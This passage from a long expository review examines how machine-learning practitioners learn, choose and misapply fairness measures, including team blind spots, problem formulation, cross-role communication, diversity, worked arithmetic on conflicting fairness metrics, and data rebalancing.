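That conclusion is hard to accept. The list included methods that few working engineers are likely to have come across, such as mutation testing for unfairness, in which a tester deliberately changes a program to find out what causes unfair results. Before rating each practice, respondents read a description of it and an example of its use on COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Someone who had just learned of a method could easily think it sounded helpful and tick "high". For 12 of the 28 practices, the most common answer about frequency was "average", which people also tend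 to choose when they are guessing.

The practices that respondents rated as most frequent are more believable, at least in part. All four involve preparing data. One is balancing the dataset, which was also the favourite remedy of Pant's interviewees. Another is multitask learning, in which engineers train one model on several tasks at once, here to serve under-represented groups better. Respondents also rated it among the three most laborious practices. Teams may use it often despite the effort, but some respondents may have been rating something simpler. Practitioners who worked through a list reported using several techniques regularly, while most of those who answered an open question from Boufaied and colleagues described none. The difference in question format probably explains much of this.

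### How self-reports distort the gap

*Social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, can lead people to underreport or overreport their ignorance. An engineer whose job depends on being an expert may be reluctant to admit to an interviewer that she does not understand a basic term. People on Prolific also have a financial reason to hide ignorance, because those who admit to having no relevant experience may miss out on paid surveys. But people can also use ignorance as an excuse, since it is more comfortable to say that the team did not understand fairness than that it did and launched anyway. This makes missing knowledge look like a bigger obstacle than it was.

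The same tendency may exaggerate the rise in awareness. Once a company has published principles on responsible AI, its employees know how they are expected to answer when a researcher asks whether fairness matters. Some of the change since 2019 could therefore be in what people feel they ought to say. Recent participants also describe more established testing procedures, which suggests that some of the change is real, although these descriptions are self-reports too.

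Rising awareness can also make a shrinking gap look like a growing one, because surveys, like Pant's interviews, miss people who have not noticed their own gap. Leaving aside those who underrate themselves:

share who report a gap = share who have one × share of those who notice it × share of those who admit it

Reported ignorance can rise even as more practitioners learn what they need to know, because people report only the gaps they notice. In a hypothetical example, 80% of practitioners lack the knowledge they need, a quarter of those notice, and everyone who notices admits it, so 20% report a gap. Some years later, training has cut the share who lack the knowledge to 60%, but fairness has become a familiar topic and two-thirds of them now notice, so 40% report a gap. Something similar may well have happened in practice, because a team has no reason to wonder which fairness measure to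 use until it starts testing for fairness, and then the question comes up constantly.

The steady complaints about missing knowledge are therefore hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2021 to 2025 in which people who wanted to use fairness toolkits did not understand the differences between the measures. Practitioners may have learned very little in those years, or they may have learned a good deal while the work became more demanding and newcomers kept arriving with the same questions.

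Researchers could find out by testing people instead of asking them how much they know. The interviewers' request for an example was a simple test, and it exposed P23's mistake at once. Ferrara and colleagues describe a more formal test by Saha and colleagues (2020), which measured how well non-experts understood demographic parity, equalized odds and a related measure. If researchers gave a test like this to similar groups of practitioners a few years apart, they could see whether knowledge was improving. To learn whether knowledge makes systems fairer, they would also need to teach some practitioners and not others, then compare the models the two groups built. Of the 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found only two with controlled experiments of any kind.

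## Blind spots, domain knowledge and communication between roles

A team has a *blind spot* when no member thinks to check a particular group or form of harm. For example, a team testing a program that marks essays might not think to compare native speakers of English with everyone else. Fairness measures are of no use here until someone thinks of that comparison, and a written test can show whether an engineer understands demographic parity but not whether she would think of it. Blind spots are hard to study because a team's results cover only the comparisons it made, so the results don't show which groups were overlooked.

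### Looking for the harms a team can imagine

Much of the evidence on blind spots comes from Holstein and Wortman Vaughan's interviews with 35 people in 25 product teams at ten large companies. The researchers approached some teams because their products had been in the news for unfair behaviour. Many interviewees had put a lot of time into fairness, sometimes without their managers' support, so indifference probably does not explain their blind spots.

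Most interviewees wanted help working out which groups to consider. The technical director who gave the essay-marking example said that people usually start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender, even though the groups that matter depend on the product. A team that worked through a list of legally protected attributes could easily miss non-native speakers.

Customers of one team's photo-captioning software complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but regularly misidentified major celebrities from others. The team's own unfamiliarity with these celebrities made the problem harder to notice and harder to fix. The obvious fix was to add more pictures of them, but a developer explained that nobody on the team knew what all of them looked like. The developer knew Beyoncé's face but not those of Taiwanese stars, and so could not easily tell whether a picture had the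 right name attached.

The same team did catch its software labelling female doctors as nurses. Its members had discussed possible problems in advance and designed their test data to reveal them. This stereotype is so familiar that someone on the team was likely to think of it. The team eventually replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

Several other teams held similar meetings, where everyone tried to list what could go wrong, and a few used fairness quizzes when hiring. Such a list is limited by the combined experience of the people who write it. An engineer who worked on image classification described how teams learn of the problems they miss: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Relying on complaints is a poor safeguard against harms that the victims cannot see. Fans notice when software gets a celebrity's name wrong, but a patient whom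 the hospital model ranked too low could not know that equally ill patients ranked higher.

The survey of 267 practitioners suggests that these worries were common. Holstein and Wortman Vaughan asked 80% of respondents about help with identifying relevant groups, and 62% of those said it would be very or extremely useful. They asked 71% about tools for pooling knowledge of fairness problems between teams, and 67% of those said the same. People readily call a hypothetical tool useful, so respondents' accounts of their own teams are better evidence. Just over half (51%) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after releasing a system, despite running user studies. The researchers asked 63% of respondents whether their team had ever found a potential fairness problem, and about half of those said it had. Of those who said it had not, 80%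 suspected there were undetected problems.

Missing knowledge can also distort the data a team collects. An engineer on an essay-marking product said the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, which were very rare in what the data-collection team supplied. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect from. A practitioner working on educational software pointed out that a team may know a school's demographics but not that only its gifted or remedial pupils use the product, which a teacher there could have told them.

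### Choosing what to predict

A blind spot can take effect before there are any data to examine. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project in which a company repeatedly changed what it wanted a model to predict. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. Its subsidiary "CarCorp" collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history, and sold these details to car dealers as sales leads. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff had to turn "quality" into something a model could predict, and they did so in stages:

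1. The business staff agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, which they took to mean a person for whom the dealer can arrange a loan.
2. Dealers approve different people, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance them.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without this information, and the staff decided to use credit scores in place of dealers' decisions.
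4. CarCorp had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Different suppliers used overlapping ranges. The business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the task became sorting people into those above 500 and those below.

In the matching version, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. In the final version, people who scored below 500 might never reach one, even if some dealers had financed people like them before. The model could barely distinguish between people with scores close to 500, and the company eventually halted the project before it reached that point.

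Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of these choices. The researchers do not argue that the first version was fairer. Matching would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually ignored. To choose between the two, the staff would have needed to decide which unfairness was worse and to know how dealers made decisions, which the business analysts did not fully understand.

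A fairness measure could have shown whether the model recognised scores above 500 equally well in different groups, but not whether 500 was the right place to draw the line. The hospital model had the same kind of problem, because testing how well it predicted cost could not show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

It is less clear that ignorance kept ethics out of the discussion. Passi and Barocas attribute the changes mostly to the available data, the price of buying more, and what the business needed. The staff might well have chosen the same threshold after a full debate.

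Many practitioners seem to look for bias elsewhere, though. In their companion paper on the 22 interviews, Pant and colleagues report that 18 participants described bias in terms of unsuitable datasets and two in terms of unsuitable algorithms. The causes they list do not include a badly chosen prediction target. Someone with this idea of bias would probably have checked whether CarCorp's records were balanced, and might have found nothing wrong.

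Practice has improved since Passi and Barocas did their fieldwork. In their review, Deng and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which many teams considered sensitive attributes and possible harm to marginalised groups while they were still framing the problem. Some teams also brought in designers and user researchers, who knew how people experienced the product. Fairness toolkits have been slower to change and still mostly examine a model's predictions, which exist only after the team has chosen what to predict.

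### Getting knowledge from other people

No team can know everything about the people its system will affect, so it has to get some of that knowledge elsewhere. Pant and colleagues asked their 22 participants who or what helped them reduce bias. Seven named domain experts, such as doctors for a medical system, and eight named colleagues, including lawyers, senior engineers and testers. Thirteen named at least one of these two groups. Only two mentioned feedback from users. Six mentioned technical resources such as GitHub, ChatGPT and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. P6, a data scientist in Australia, typed the problem into Google and read how other people had solved it.

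These sources are most useful to someone who already has a question. P7's team asked doctors and professors when it was in doubt, but a team won't have doubts about a feature it has never considered. An expert can help with a blind spot only if the team asks an open question, such as which patients its data might misrepresent, or the expert sees the plans and can object to something nobody asked about.

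The timing of the consultation also matters. P5, an AI engineer in Australia, worked at a company whose internal ethics team examined models after training. By then, changing the prediction target means starting again. Pant and colleagues recommend involving domain experts from when the problem is defined until the finished system is being monitored, and the CarCorp and hospital cases support this advice. In the hospital case, someone who had studied access to health care could have questioned the use of cost at the start.

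Deng and colleagues report that more companies now bring in outside experts, especially in health care, but that practical difficulties limit what these experts can do. Good experts are expensive and busy, and in two recent studies, attempts to involve them in evaluating models failed because the budget was too small and the schedules did not match. Privacy rules can also prevent developers from showing clinicians the data they want advice about. In one study of medical AI, the experts worried that companies' desire for speed and profit conflicted with patient care, so companies may not like the advice they pay for.

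Teams also consult users more than they did in 2019. Since 2023, researchers have found companies asking users to test products and provoke failures, and some companies keep databases of the problems users report. This is better than waiting for people to complain online, but it usually happens after the company has settled the main features. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data.

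The workers who label training data look at individual examples all day and could spot biased labelling instructions, but their employers rarely learn what they have noticed. Deng and colleagues found that these workers often lack training in what to look for, and that they have few ways to raise concerns because many work through outside suppliers.

### When somebody on the team already knows

A team can also miss a harm that its members know enough to prevent. Suppose that a lender's model takes points off for every month in which an applicant receives no wages. Four people each know one relevant fact:

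- The data scientist knows how the model treats months without wages.
- A loan officer knows that local farm workers earn wages for only eight months of the year, save enough for the other four, and repay as reliably as anyone else.
- The product manager knows from market research that most of these farm workers belong to one ethnic minority.
- The lawyer knows that a rule that puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage may be illegal unless the lender can justify it.

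The data scientist tests the model for fairness by comparing men and women, because the lender records applicants' sex but not their ethnicity or occupation. As in the earlier example, we assume she can find out which refused applicants would have repaid. Of the 1,000 men who would repay, 50 are farm workers. The model wrongly refuses 30 of the farm workers and 95 of the other 950 men. The figures for women are the same.

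The true positive rate is therefore 87.5% for both sexes, and she reports no disparity. The rate is 40% for farm workers and 90% for everyone else. The lawyer reads the report and approves the launch. The loan officer hears farm workers complain but assumes that head office had good reasons.

Together, these four people know everything they need, but the data scientist needed to ask the loan officer which reliable borrowers would look unreliable on paper. A course on fairness measures would not have helped her, because she chose a reasonable measure and calculated it correctly.

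### Where communication between roles fails

People in different roles on a team have trouble sharing what they know with each other. Deng and colleagues found that data scientists and engineers often lack training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to designers, managers and compliance staff. A compliance officer who reads that the true positive rate is 90% for group A and 80% for group B may not realise that the model refuses creditworthy people in group B twice as often.

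People with backgrounds in law, ethics and design struggle to turn a policy into instructions that an engineer can follow. A policy that forbids unjustified disparities, for instance, does not specify which groups to compare, what size of gap is acceptable, or what to do when group membership isn't recorded. In interview studies from 2021 to 2024, many product managers and compliance professionals felt unprepared to write such instructions. User researchers and product managers who tried to plan fairness tests often underestimated the technical limits and the resources they would need.

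Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, studied how people try to overcome these difficulties. Their 23 participants, from 17 companies, included data scientists, designers, product managers and subject-matter experts. The researchers interviewed 17 of them, then held five workshops that brought together people from different roles and companies. All the participants had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so the study shows what committed people do but not how common their methods are.

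The participants said that engineers and data scientists looked for unfairness in the model's outputs, while designers and product managers thought about the harms that users notice but often could not turn a customer's concern into a test. One product manager held "co-evaluation meetings", where the whole team looked at the model's false positive and false negative rates and discussed what each kind of error would mean in use. Before each step in building the model, the product staff had to provide a fairness requirement and the engineers a guideline for meeting it. In the farm-worker example, a meeting like this might have prompted the loan officer to speak, if the team had invited one.

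A data scientist in health care worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained equalized odds and demographic parity using situations from the company's own services. Elsewhere, a product manager added examples to the company's general fairness guidelines, showing how each one applied to a product that detects the mood of a text. Both documents addressed a common complaint that published guidance is too abstract to apply. One subject-matter expert discovered that some colleagues did not even know that AI systems could cause *representational harms*, in which a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. Colleagues who agreed on every definition in a glossary of error rates could still overlook these harms.

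Several designers and product managers used numbers to get engineers' attention. One gave each model feature a score from 1 to 10 and found that engineers "just don't like low scores". Another, in the same role at a different company, used a toolkit to calculate demographic disparity, which made the subject easier to discuss with data scientists, but felt that the figure left out much of what mattered about fairness. That omission matters because if a team discusses only what it can score, knowledge like the loan officer's will affect the decision only after someone has turned it into a number, and nobody will do that until they know it is important.

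Sometimes clear guidance on fairness did not reach the people who needed it. A data scientist at a large company wrote a checklist to help product teams spot racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. Engineers may have found the checklist easy to understand, but they had no obligation to read it. The data scientist and a teammate then added fairness questions to a privacy questionnaire that every team already had to complete before a launch, and people from other teams began to ask how they could work on fairness.

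For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 machine-learning practitioners at seven very large technology companies in 2022. All of them built *recommender systems*, the software that chooses which products, posts or videos a person sees. Legal teams got involved at the start, when the practitioners requested data, and told them which features they must not use. The practitioners spoke very well of these teams, although earlier studies had often found engineers at odds with lawyers who regarded any measurement of unfairness as a legal risk.

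The companies also had specialist fairness teams, which typically gave their first advice after the model was in use. Most practitioners could decide whether to follow it. One said they would normally remove a single feature if the fairness team asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work would need broader discussion. The practitioners and the fairness specialists lacked a shared vocabulary.

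The lawyers' advice was early, specific and compulsory, while the fairness teams' advice was late and optional. Because the advice differed in so many ways, we cannot tell from the interviews how much clearer language alone would have helped the fairness teams. The advice that got through most easily was also limited, because forbidding the use of a sensitive attribute gives engineers a definite instruction but leaves all the proxies in the data.

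Knowledge can also get lost between projects. The practitioners usually started with fairness measures from earlier work and ended up writing more than five new ones for a typical project. About half had trouble reusing their company's old measures. One practitioner could find a measure's code and comments but, without a record of the context, couldn't tell whether it suited the new system. A measure designed because farm workers have irregular wages looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know the reason for it.

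Deng and colleagues report that documentation has become more routine since 2023, and that some companies now count it in employees' performance targets. Researchers have also begun to design documents for several roles, such as an impact-assessment template that developers and compliance specialists helped create. These should make communication easier, but standards still vary between teams, and some practitioners worry that filling in the forms will replace thinking about the answers.

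### Whether diverse teams have fewer blind spots

If a team checks only for harms its members can imagine, one remedy is to hire people who will imagine different ones. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) asked 25 people at a software company in Brazil and Portugal how this worked in practice. Their four teams were building a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil company, a language-model application for education, and a facial-recognition system for a cosmetics company. Eight were women and one was non-binary. Twenty were White, four mixed-race and one Black, and two had disabilities.

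The most convincing example involves a deaf colleague. One interviewee said this person's presence led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the system, and another said that having someone from the deaf community "completely changed the way we worked". A third said that without deaf people the company would have spent much effort and money trying to understand the problem. These accounts are believable because they explain what the colleague contributed. A deaf person is likely to know things about communicating with hearing people that a hearing engineer would not think to ask about.

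That contribution depended on the person's background being relevant to the product. A team of hearing people, with equal numbers of men and women from five continents, could have had the same blind spot about deaf users. Outside advisers might also have pointed it out, but a colleague is there every day and can object to a plan without being asked.

Other examples are weaker evidence that the team's makeup mattered. One interviewee's team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, and other visible skin conditions that standard models had failed to represent. This improved the data, but an engineer who had read about skin conditions could have suggested it. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same four projects, quotes someone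 who realised the importance of diversity when "our model only recognized actions performed by white people". That team learned of the problem from the model's output. Varied test data would have revealed it whoever was on the team, though a more varied team might have thought of collecting such data sooner.

The researchers sorted the interviewees' accounts into six roles that diversity plays, among them spotting bias, encouraging empathy and acting as a safeguard. All six are benefits. Nobody reported conflict or poor communication, although other research on diverse software teams has found both. As the researchers acknowledge, they had framed the study around reducing bias, and the interviewees, who were not anonymous to them, may have given socially acceptable answers. It would take some nerve to tell an interviewer that a diverse team had made no difference. The researchers also did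 not compare the systems with those of less diverse teams, so the study shows what practitioners believe diversity does rather than how much it reduces bias. (The reported interview times do not add up either. Even 22 interviews of at least 23 minutes would come to more than eight hours, but the paper gives a total of four hours and 49 minutes.)

The interviews offer little support for the stronger claim, often made, that women or members of minorities will write less biased code. A randomised experiment with about 400 engineers found no evidence for it either. There is no obvious reason to expect such an effect when the bias comes from the data. If a Black engineer had trained the hospital model on the same costs, it would have learned the same pattern. The engineer might have been more likely to question the use of cost, but only if they knew something about how access to care affects spending,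 which people do not learn simply by being Black.

Teams also cannot hire someone from every group. Practitioners in Yan and colleagues' study said they had thousands of groups to consider, and Holstein and Wortman Vaughan concluded that recruiting more diverse teams may help with products sold worldwide but will not be enough.

A team member who sees a problem may be unwilling to raise it. In a study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, an engineer who knew more about fairness than anyone else on her team said that, as a woman of colour, she often felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why it should be a priority. It was left to her to teach her colleagues, so the company would have lost much of what she knew if she had kept quiet.

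## Errors in choosing fairness measures and corrections

A team that knows which groups to compare still has to choose a fairness measure and, if it finds a gap, a way to close it. Practitioners make four mistakes at this stage that simple arithmetic can expose. They treat accuracy as fairness, assume that deleting the sensitive attribute solves the problem, expect one model to satisfy every measure, or rebalance the data regardless of what caused the unfairness.

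Much of the evidence comes from studies of fairness toolkits, because researchers can watch people make these choices as they use one. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 practitioners in 2022 with between two and 15 years' experience of machine learning. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used IBM's similar toolkit, AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience of fairness work. All 30 received the same dataset and a brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days, and they explained aloud how they would proceed. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

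### Treating accuracy as fairness

The lender's model was equally accurate for groups A and B, although it refused creditworthy people in group B twice as often. A team that calculates a single accuracy figure for everybody can miss much larger differences. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for 95% of its users and 60% of the time for the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9025 + 0.0300 = 93.25%

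Most teams would be happy with that. But if the model has 10,000 users, it makes 475 mistakes about the 9,500 people in the majority and 200 about the 500 in the minority, so about 30% of the mistakes affect 5% of the users.

Overall accuracy also favours the wrong improvements. The majority is 19 times as large as the minority, so one extra point of accuracy for the majority raises the overall figure as much as 19 extra points for the minority. Suppose the team trains a second model that is 96% accurate for the majority and 45% accurate for the minority. Its overall accuracy is 93.45%, so a team that picks the model with the higher overall accuracy will choose it, even though it is wrong for 55% of the minority.

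Calculating accuracy for each group would reveal this if the test data included enough people from the minority. A test set of 1,000 users would contain about 50 of them. With so few, the margin of error around a true accuracy of 60% is about 14 points in either direction, so the team might easily measure 70% and underestimate the problem.

Pant and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, half of whom used accuracy to define fairness or to check for it. Balayn and colleagues found that participants with little machine-learning experience did not consider the limits of accuracy even as a measure of how well a model works. If one patient in ten returns to hospital within 30 days, a model that predicts that nobody will return is 90% accurate. It also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, because its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are zero for every group.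 A team that checked only accuracy and the differences in these rates between groups would find nothing wrong with the model.

Three participants knew a lot about machine learning but had never worked on fairness. They had not heard of equalized odds, but they still evaluated the model separately for different groups. People with some fairness training but less machine-learning experience often did not do this. The sample is very small, but it suggests that fairness checks depend partly on ordinary skill in testing models.

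### Deleting the sensitive attribute

A model can still discriminate by sex or race after a team removes the column that records it, because other columns can act as proxies. Researchers call removing the column *fairness through unawareness*. The approach seems reasonable because a model cannot use a column it does not have, and in some fields the law restricts the use of such data anyway.

Suppose that 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one postcode, and that the lender rejects everyone who lives there and approves everyone else. The rule does not mention groups, but it approves 80% of group A and only 20% of group B. With 100 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, as before, the lender approves 80 people from group A and 40 from group B.

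Nobody has to write such a rule, because a model can learn it from old decisions. Imagine that the lender's staff used to approve everyone in group A and refuse everyone in group B. A data scientist deletes the group column and trains a model to predict what the staff would have decided:

1. The postcode contains 20 applicants from group A and 160 from group B. The staff approved 20 of these 180 people, or 11%.
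2. The other postcodes contain 80 applicants from group A and 40 from group B. The staff approved 80 of these 120 people, or 67%.
3. If the model has only the postcode to go on, it makes the fewest mistakes by refusing everyone in that postcode and approving everyone else.

Deleting the column has reduced the discrimination but not ended it. It has also led the model to unfairly refuse 20 people in group A because of who their neighbours are.

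Deleting the postcode too would work in this example, but real datasets contain many weak proxies, most of which also help to predict repayment. A team that deleted them all would have little data left to build a model with.

A lender that deletes the sensitive attribute from its records, and not only from the model's inputs, makes the problem worse because it can no longer calculate approval rates or true positive rates for each group. It therefore cannot find out whether postcodes are causing unequal results between groups. People testing the model need the attribute even though the model itself may not. Sometimes the model needs it too, for instance when an illness takes a different course in men and women. Researchers use the term *fairness through awareness* for the opposite principle, that a team has to take account of the relevant differences between people to treat them fairly.

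Practitioners made this mistake in a study published in 2022 by Deng and other researchers. Participants thought aloud as they learned to use fairness toolkits, and the researchers then ran an anonymous online survey to see how widely their findings applied. In their later review, Deng and colleagues report that participants who considered sex a sensitive attribute tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring it while preparing the data. These participants had correctly identified an attribute that needed attention, but they did not know that other features could act as proxies for it.

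This gap in knowledge about proxies may be easy to fill. When an interviewer in Balayn's study mentioned proxies, one participant realised that protecting some variables "doesn't mean that you have removed completely that bias". The postcode arithmetic takes a few minutes to teach. Deciding what to do about a proxy that also has a legitimate use is harder, and arithmetic can't settle it.

### Expecting one model to satisfy every measure

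When groups repay loans at different rates, no model can have equal approval rates, equal error rates and equal precision across them. This follows from the definitions of the measures, so improving the model cannot achieve all three, though a team might reasonably hope it would.

Let p be the share of a group's applicants who would repay, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. As a share of all the group's applicants, the model approves p·TPR who would repay and (1 − p)·FPR who would not, so

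precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Now suppose the lender improves its model until it satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 15% in both groups. As before, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay.

- Group A: 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 90%
- Group B: 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.27 / 0.375 = 72%

The two groups now have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the same rate among those who would not. Yet 28% of the loans to group B go bad, compared with 10% of those to group A. A larger share of group B's applicants would not repay, so the same false positive rate results in more bad loans for every good one. The model also approves 60% of applicants in group A but only 37.5% in group B, so it does not satisfy demographic parity either.

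The lender could aim for equal precision instead. To reach 90% precision in group B without refusing any more creditworthy people, it would have to approve only six of the 140 applicants who would not repay, instead of 21. The false positive rate in group B would fall to 4.3% while group A's stayed at 15%, which violates equalized odds because applicants who would not repay would be three and a half times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

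The table compares these two models with a third, which has equal precision and equal selection rates. Each cell gives group A's figure, then group B's. A real lender might not be able to build all three, since each requires a certain level of skill at predicting repayment.

| | Equalized odds | Equal precision and true positive rates | Equal precision and demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60%, 37.5% | 60%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
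| True positive rate | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 45%, 90% |
| False positive rate | 15%, 15% | 15%, 4.3% | 7.5%, 4.3% |
| Precision | 90%, 72% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

The model with equal precision and demographic parity refuses 33 of the 60 people in group A who would have repaid, which the team would miss if it checked only those two measures.

No model can give two groups equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal precision if the share of reliable applicants, p, differs between them. A group's selection rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, or FPR + p·(TPR − FPR). If the groups have the same error rates but different values of p, their selection rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR. Such a model approves unreliable applicants at the same rate as reliable ones, so it does no better than chance. Its precision is then p, which differs between the groups. If the model approves nobody, its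 precision is undefined.

However, the conflict can be mild when the groups' repayment rates are close. If 55% of group B would repay instead of 30%, a model with the same error rates would have a precision of 88% in group B and 90% in group A, and few people would object to that difference. So a team should find out how far apart the repayment rates are before it argues about measures.

The evidence that practitioners overlook the conflict is indirect. Balayn and colleagues report that 12 of their 30 participants applied every fairness measure in the toolkit without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the task. They accepted a model once certain measures, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. The 12 included six of the ten newcomers to fairness, four of the nine participants with more experience, and two of the 11 with the most. Their behavior suggests they did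 not know that they had to choose between measures, although they may not have believed that a model could pass every test.

Someone who cannot tell the measures apart will not notice that they conflict. Deng and colleagues report that toolkit users confused several measures, including disparate impact and equal opportunity. *Disparate impact* is the ratio of the groups' selection rates, while *equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates. The lender's model with equalized odds satisfies equal opportunity, but its disparate impact ratio is 37.5 / 60, or 0.625, whereas equal selection rates would give a ratio of 1. A team that confused the two measures could report the wrong result even if its code were correct.

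Running every measure also lets a team choose one after seeing the results. For the lender's original model, the gap between the groups was zero for accuracy, 6.4 points for the false positive rate and 30 points for the selection rate, so a team that wanted the model to look fair could have reported only accuracy. In the review, Deng and colleagues describe Balayn's participants as trying to justify falsely that a model was fair. That seems too harsh, because the original study describes people who accepted the numbers without questioning them, which is careless but not dishonest.

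The choice is still hard for people who know about the conflict. In *Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning* (Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi, 2025), 22 practitioners with limited experience of bias completed a take-home task and some exercises, and were then interviewed. They struggled to choose measures that suited the context and relied more on their own perspectives than on the figures. The researchers list this among the conflicts that participants left unresolved. But some personal judgement is unavoidable, because the figures cannot show whether it is worse to refuse a reliable borrower or to lend to someone who will default. The more serious worry is that one engineer may make that judgement alone, without telling anyone.

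### Rebalancing data whatever the cause

A team that has found a gap can try to close it at three points. *Preprocessing* changes the data before training, *in-processing* builds a fairness requirement into training, and *post-processing* adjusts the finished model's outputs. Rebalancing, a kind of preprocessing, works well when the model does badly on a group because the data contain too few of its members.

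Imagine a speech recogniser and 10,000 training recordings, of which 9,500 are in a common accent and 500 in a rare one. Training amounts to a search for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on these recordings. Suppose the search comes down to two candidates:

- Model 1 gets 3% of the common-accent recordings and 30% of the rare-accent recordings wrong. It makes 285 + 150 = 435 mistakes.
- Model 2 gets 5% of the common-accent recordings and 10% of the rare-accent recordings wrong. It makes 475 + 50 = 525 mistakes.

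The search selects model 1. If the engineers count each rare-accent recording 19 times, so that the two accents carry equal weight, model 1 makes 285 + 2,850 = 3,135 mistakes and model 2 makes 475 + 950 = 1,425, so the search selects model 2 instead. Model 2 makes a third as many errors for people with the rare accent and slightly more for people with the common accent. New rare-accent recordings would be better still, because counting the same 500 recordings 19 times adds no information, and the model may memorise them.

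Copying records does not correct wrong labels, like those in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 male and 200 female job applicants, and half of each group would do the job well. Its assessors recognised all 500 capable men but only 60 of the 100 capable women, and marked everyone else as unsuitable. The labels therefore show 50% of the men and 30% of the women as suitable. The team sees that it has few women and copies each woman's record until it has 1,000. Of these, 300 are labelled "suitable", which is still 30%, so a model trained on them can still learn to rate women lower.

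A more careful team might copy only the women the assessors marked as suitable, until the shares match. The model may then recommend men and women equally often. But the 40 good women the assessors turned down are still labelled unsuitable in the data. If the assessors disliked career breaks, the model will learn to reject women who have taken one and recommend other women instead.

The usual tests can miss errors in the labels completely, because the test data carry the same labels. A model that reproduced the assessors' judgements perfectly would have a measured true positive rate of 100% for both sexes, though it would really find only 60% of the good female applicants. Equalized odds and equal precision both depend on the labels, so neither would reveal a problem. Demographic parity, which does not depend on them, would show a gap of 20 points. That gap would give the team a reason to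 ask how the assessors had reached their ratings, but it would not prove that the labels were wrong, since two groups of applicants can differ in their qualifications.

A team needs some idea of where the unfairness comes from before it can choose a correction or a measure. Many practitioners appear to skip that step. In Pant's interviews, 17 of the 22 participants had rebalanced their data. Balayn and colleagues noticed that some practitioners did not know a model's design can also make it unfair, because they had absorbed the slogan "data first", which some researchers use to encourage better datasets. One participant cited Andrew Ng, a well-known advocate of that approach, as a reason to talk about data quality first. The advice is generally good, and the hospital and hiring examples are both problems with data. But people who hear "data" may think about how many examples they have and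 overlook who wrote the labels.

The word "bias" can mislead people in the same way. Some newcomers in Balayn's study understood it as a statistical skew unconnected to sensitive attributes or harm. One described a blood-pressure machine that adds its own noise, and said that anyone who knew which machine took the reading would know the bias. An engineer with this idea of bias could remove the noise from every machine without ever comparing groups of patients.

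Practitioners in the studies the review covers were also unsure how in-processing differs from post-processing, and confusing the two can have legal consequences. Post-processing may set a different threshold for each group. The lender could approve more of group B's creditworthy applicants by accepting a lower predicted chance of repayment from that group, but it would then treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which Balayn and colleagues describe as direct discrimination. One of their participants also worried about how society would react if a company admitted to altering its model's outputs this way.

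Even well-chosen corrections often work less well than hoped. Cinca's participants used correction methods on two datasets and could not eliminate the bias from either. They blamed models that reduce a complicated process to a few variables. They may well be right. Another possible reason, suggested by the arithmetic of the loan example, is that closing the gap on one measure can open a gap on another. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hort and colleagues in which correction methods were ineffective in a significant number of cases. Teams therefore have to measure the gaps again after applying a correction.

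### Learning from toolkits, and trusting them too much

Toolkit creators wanted to make these choices easier. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit, lists more than 71 measures of bias, nine correction methods and a feature that explains in words what a result means. It also acknowledges that researchers had not yet established which measures and corrections were best, so newcomers get many options but little help choosing among them.

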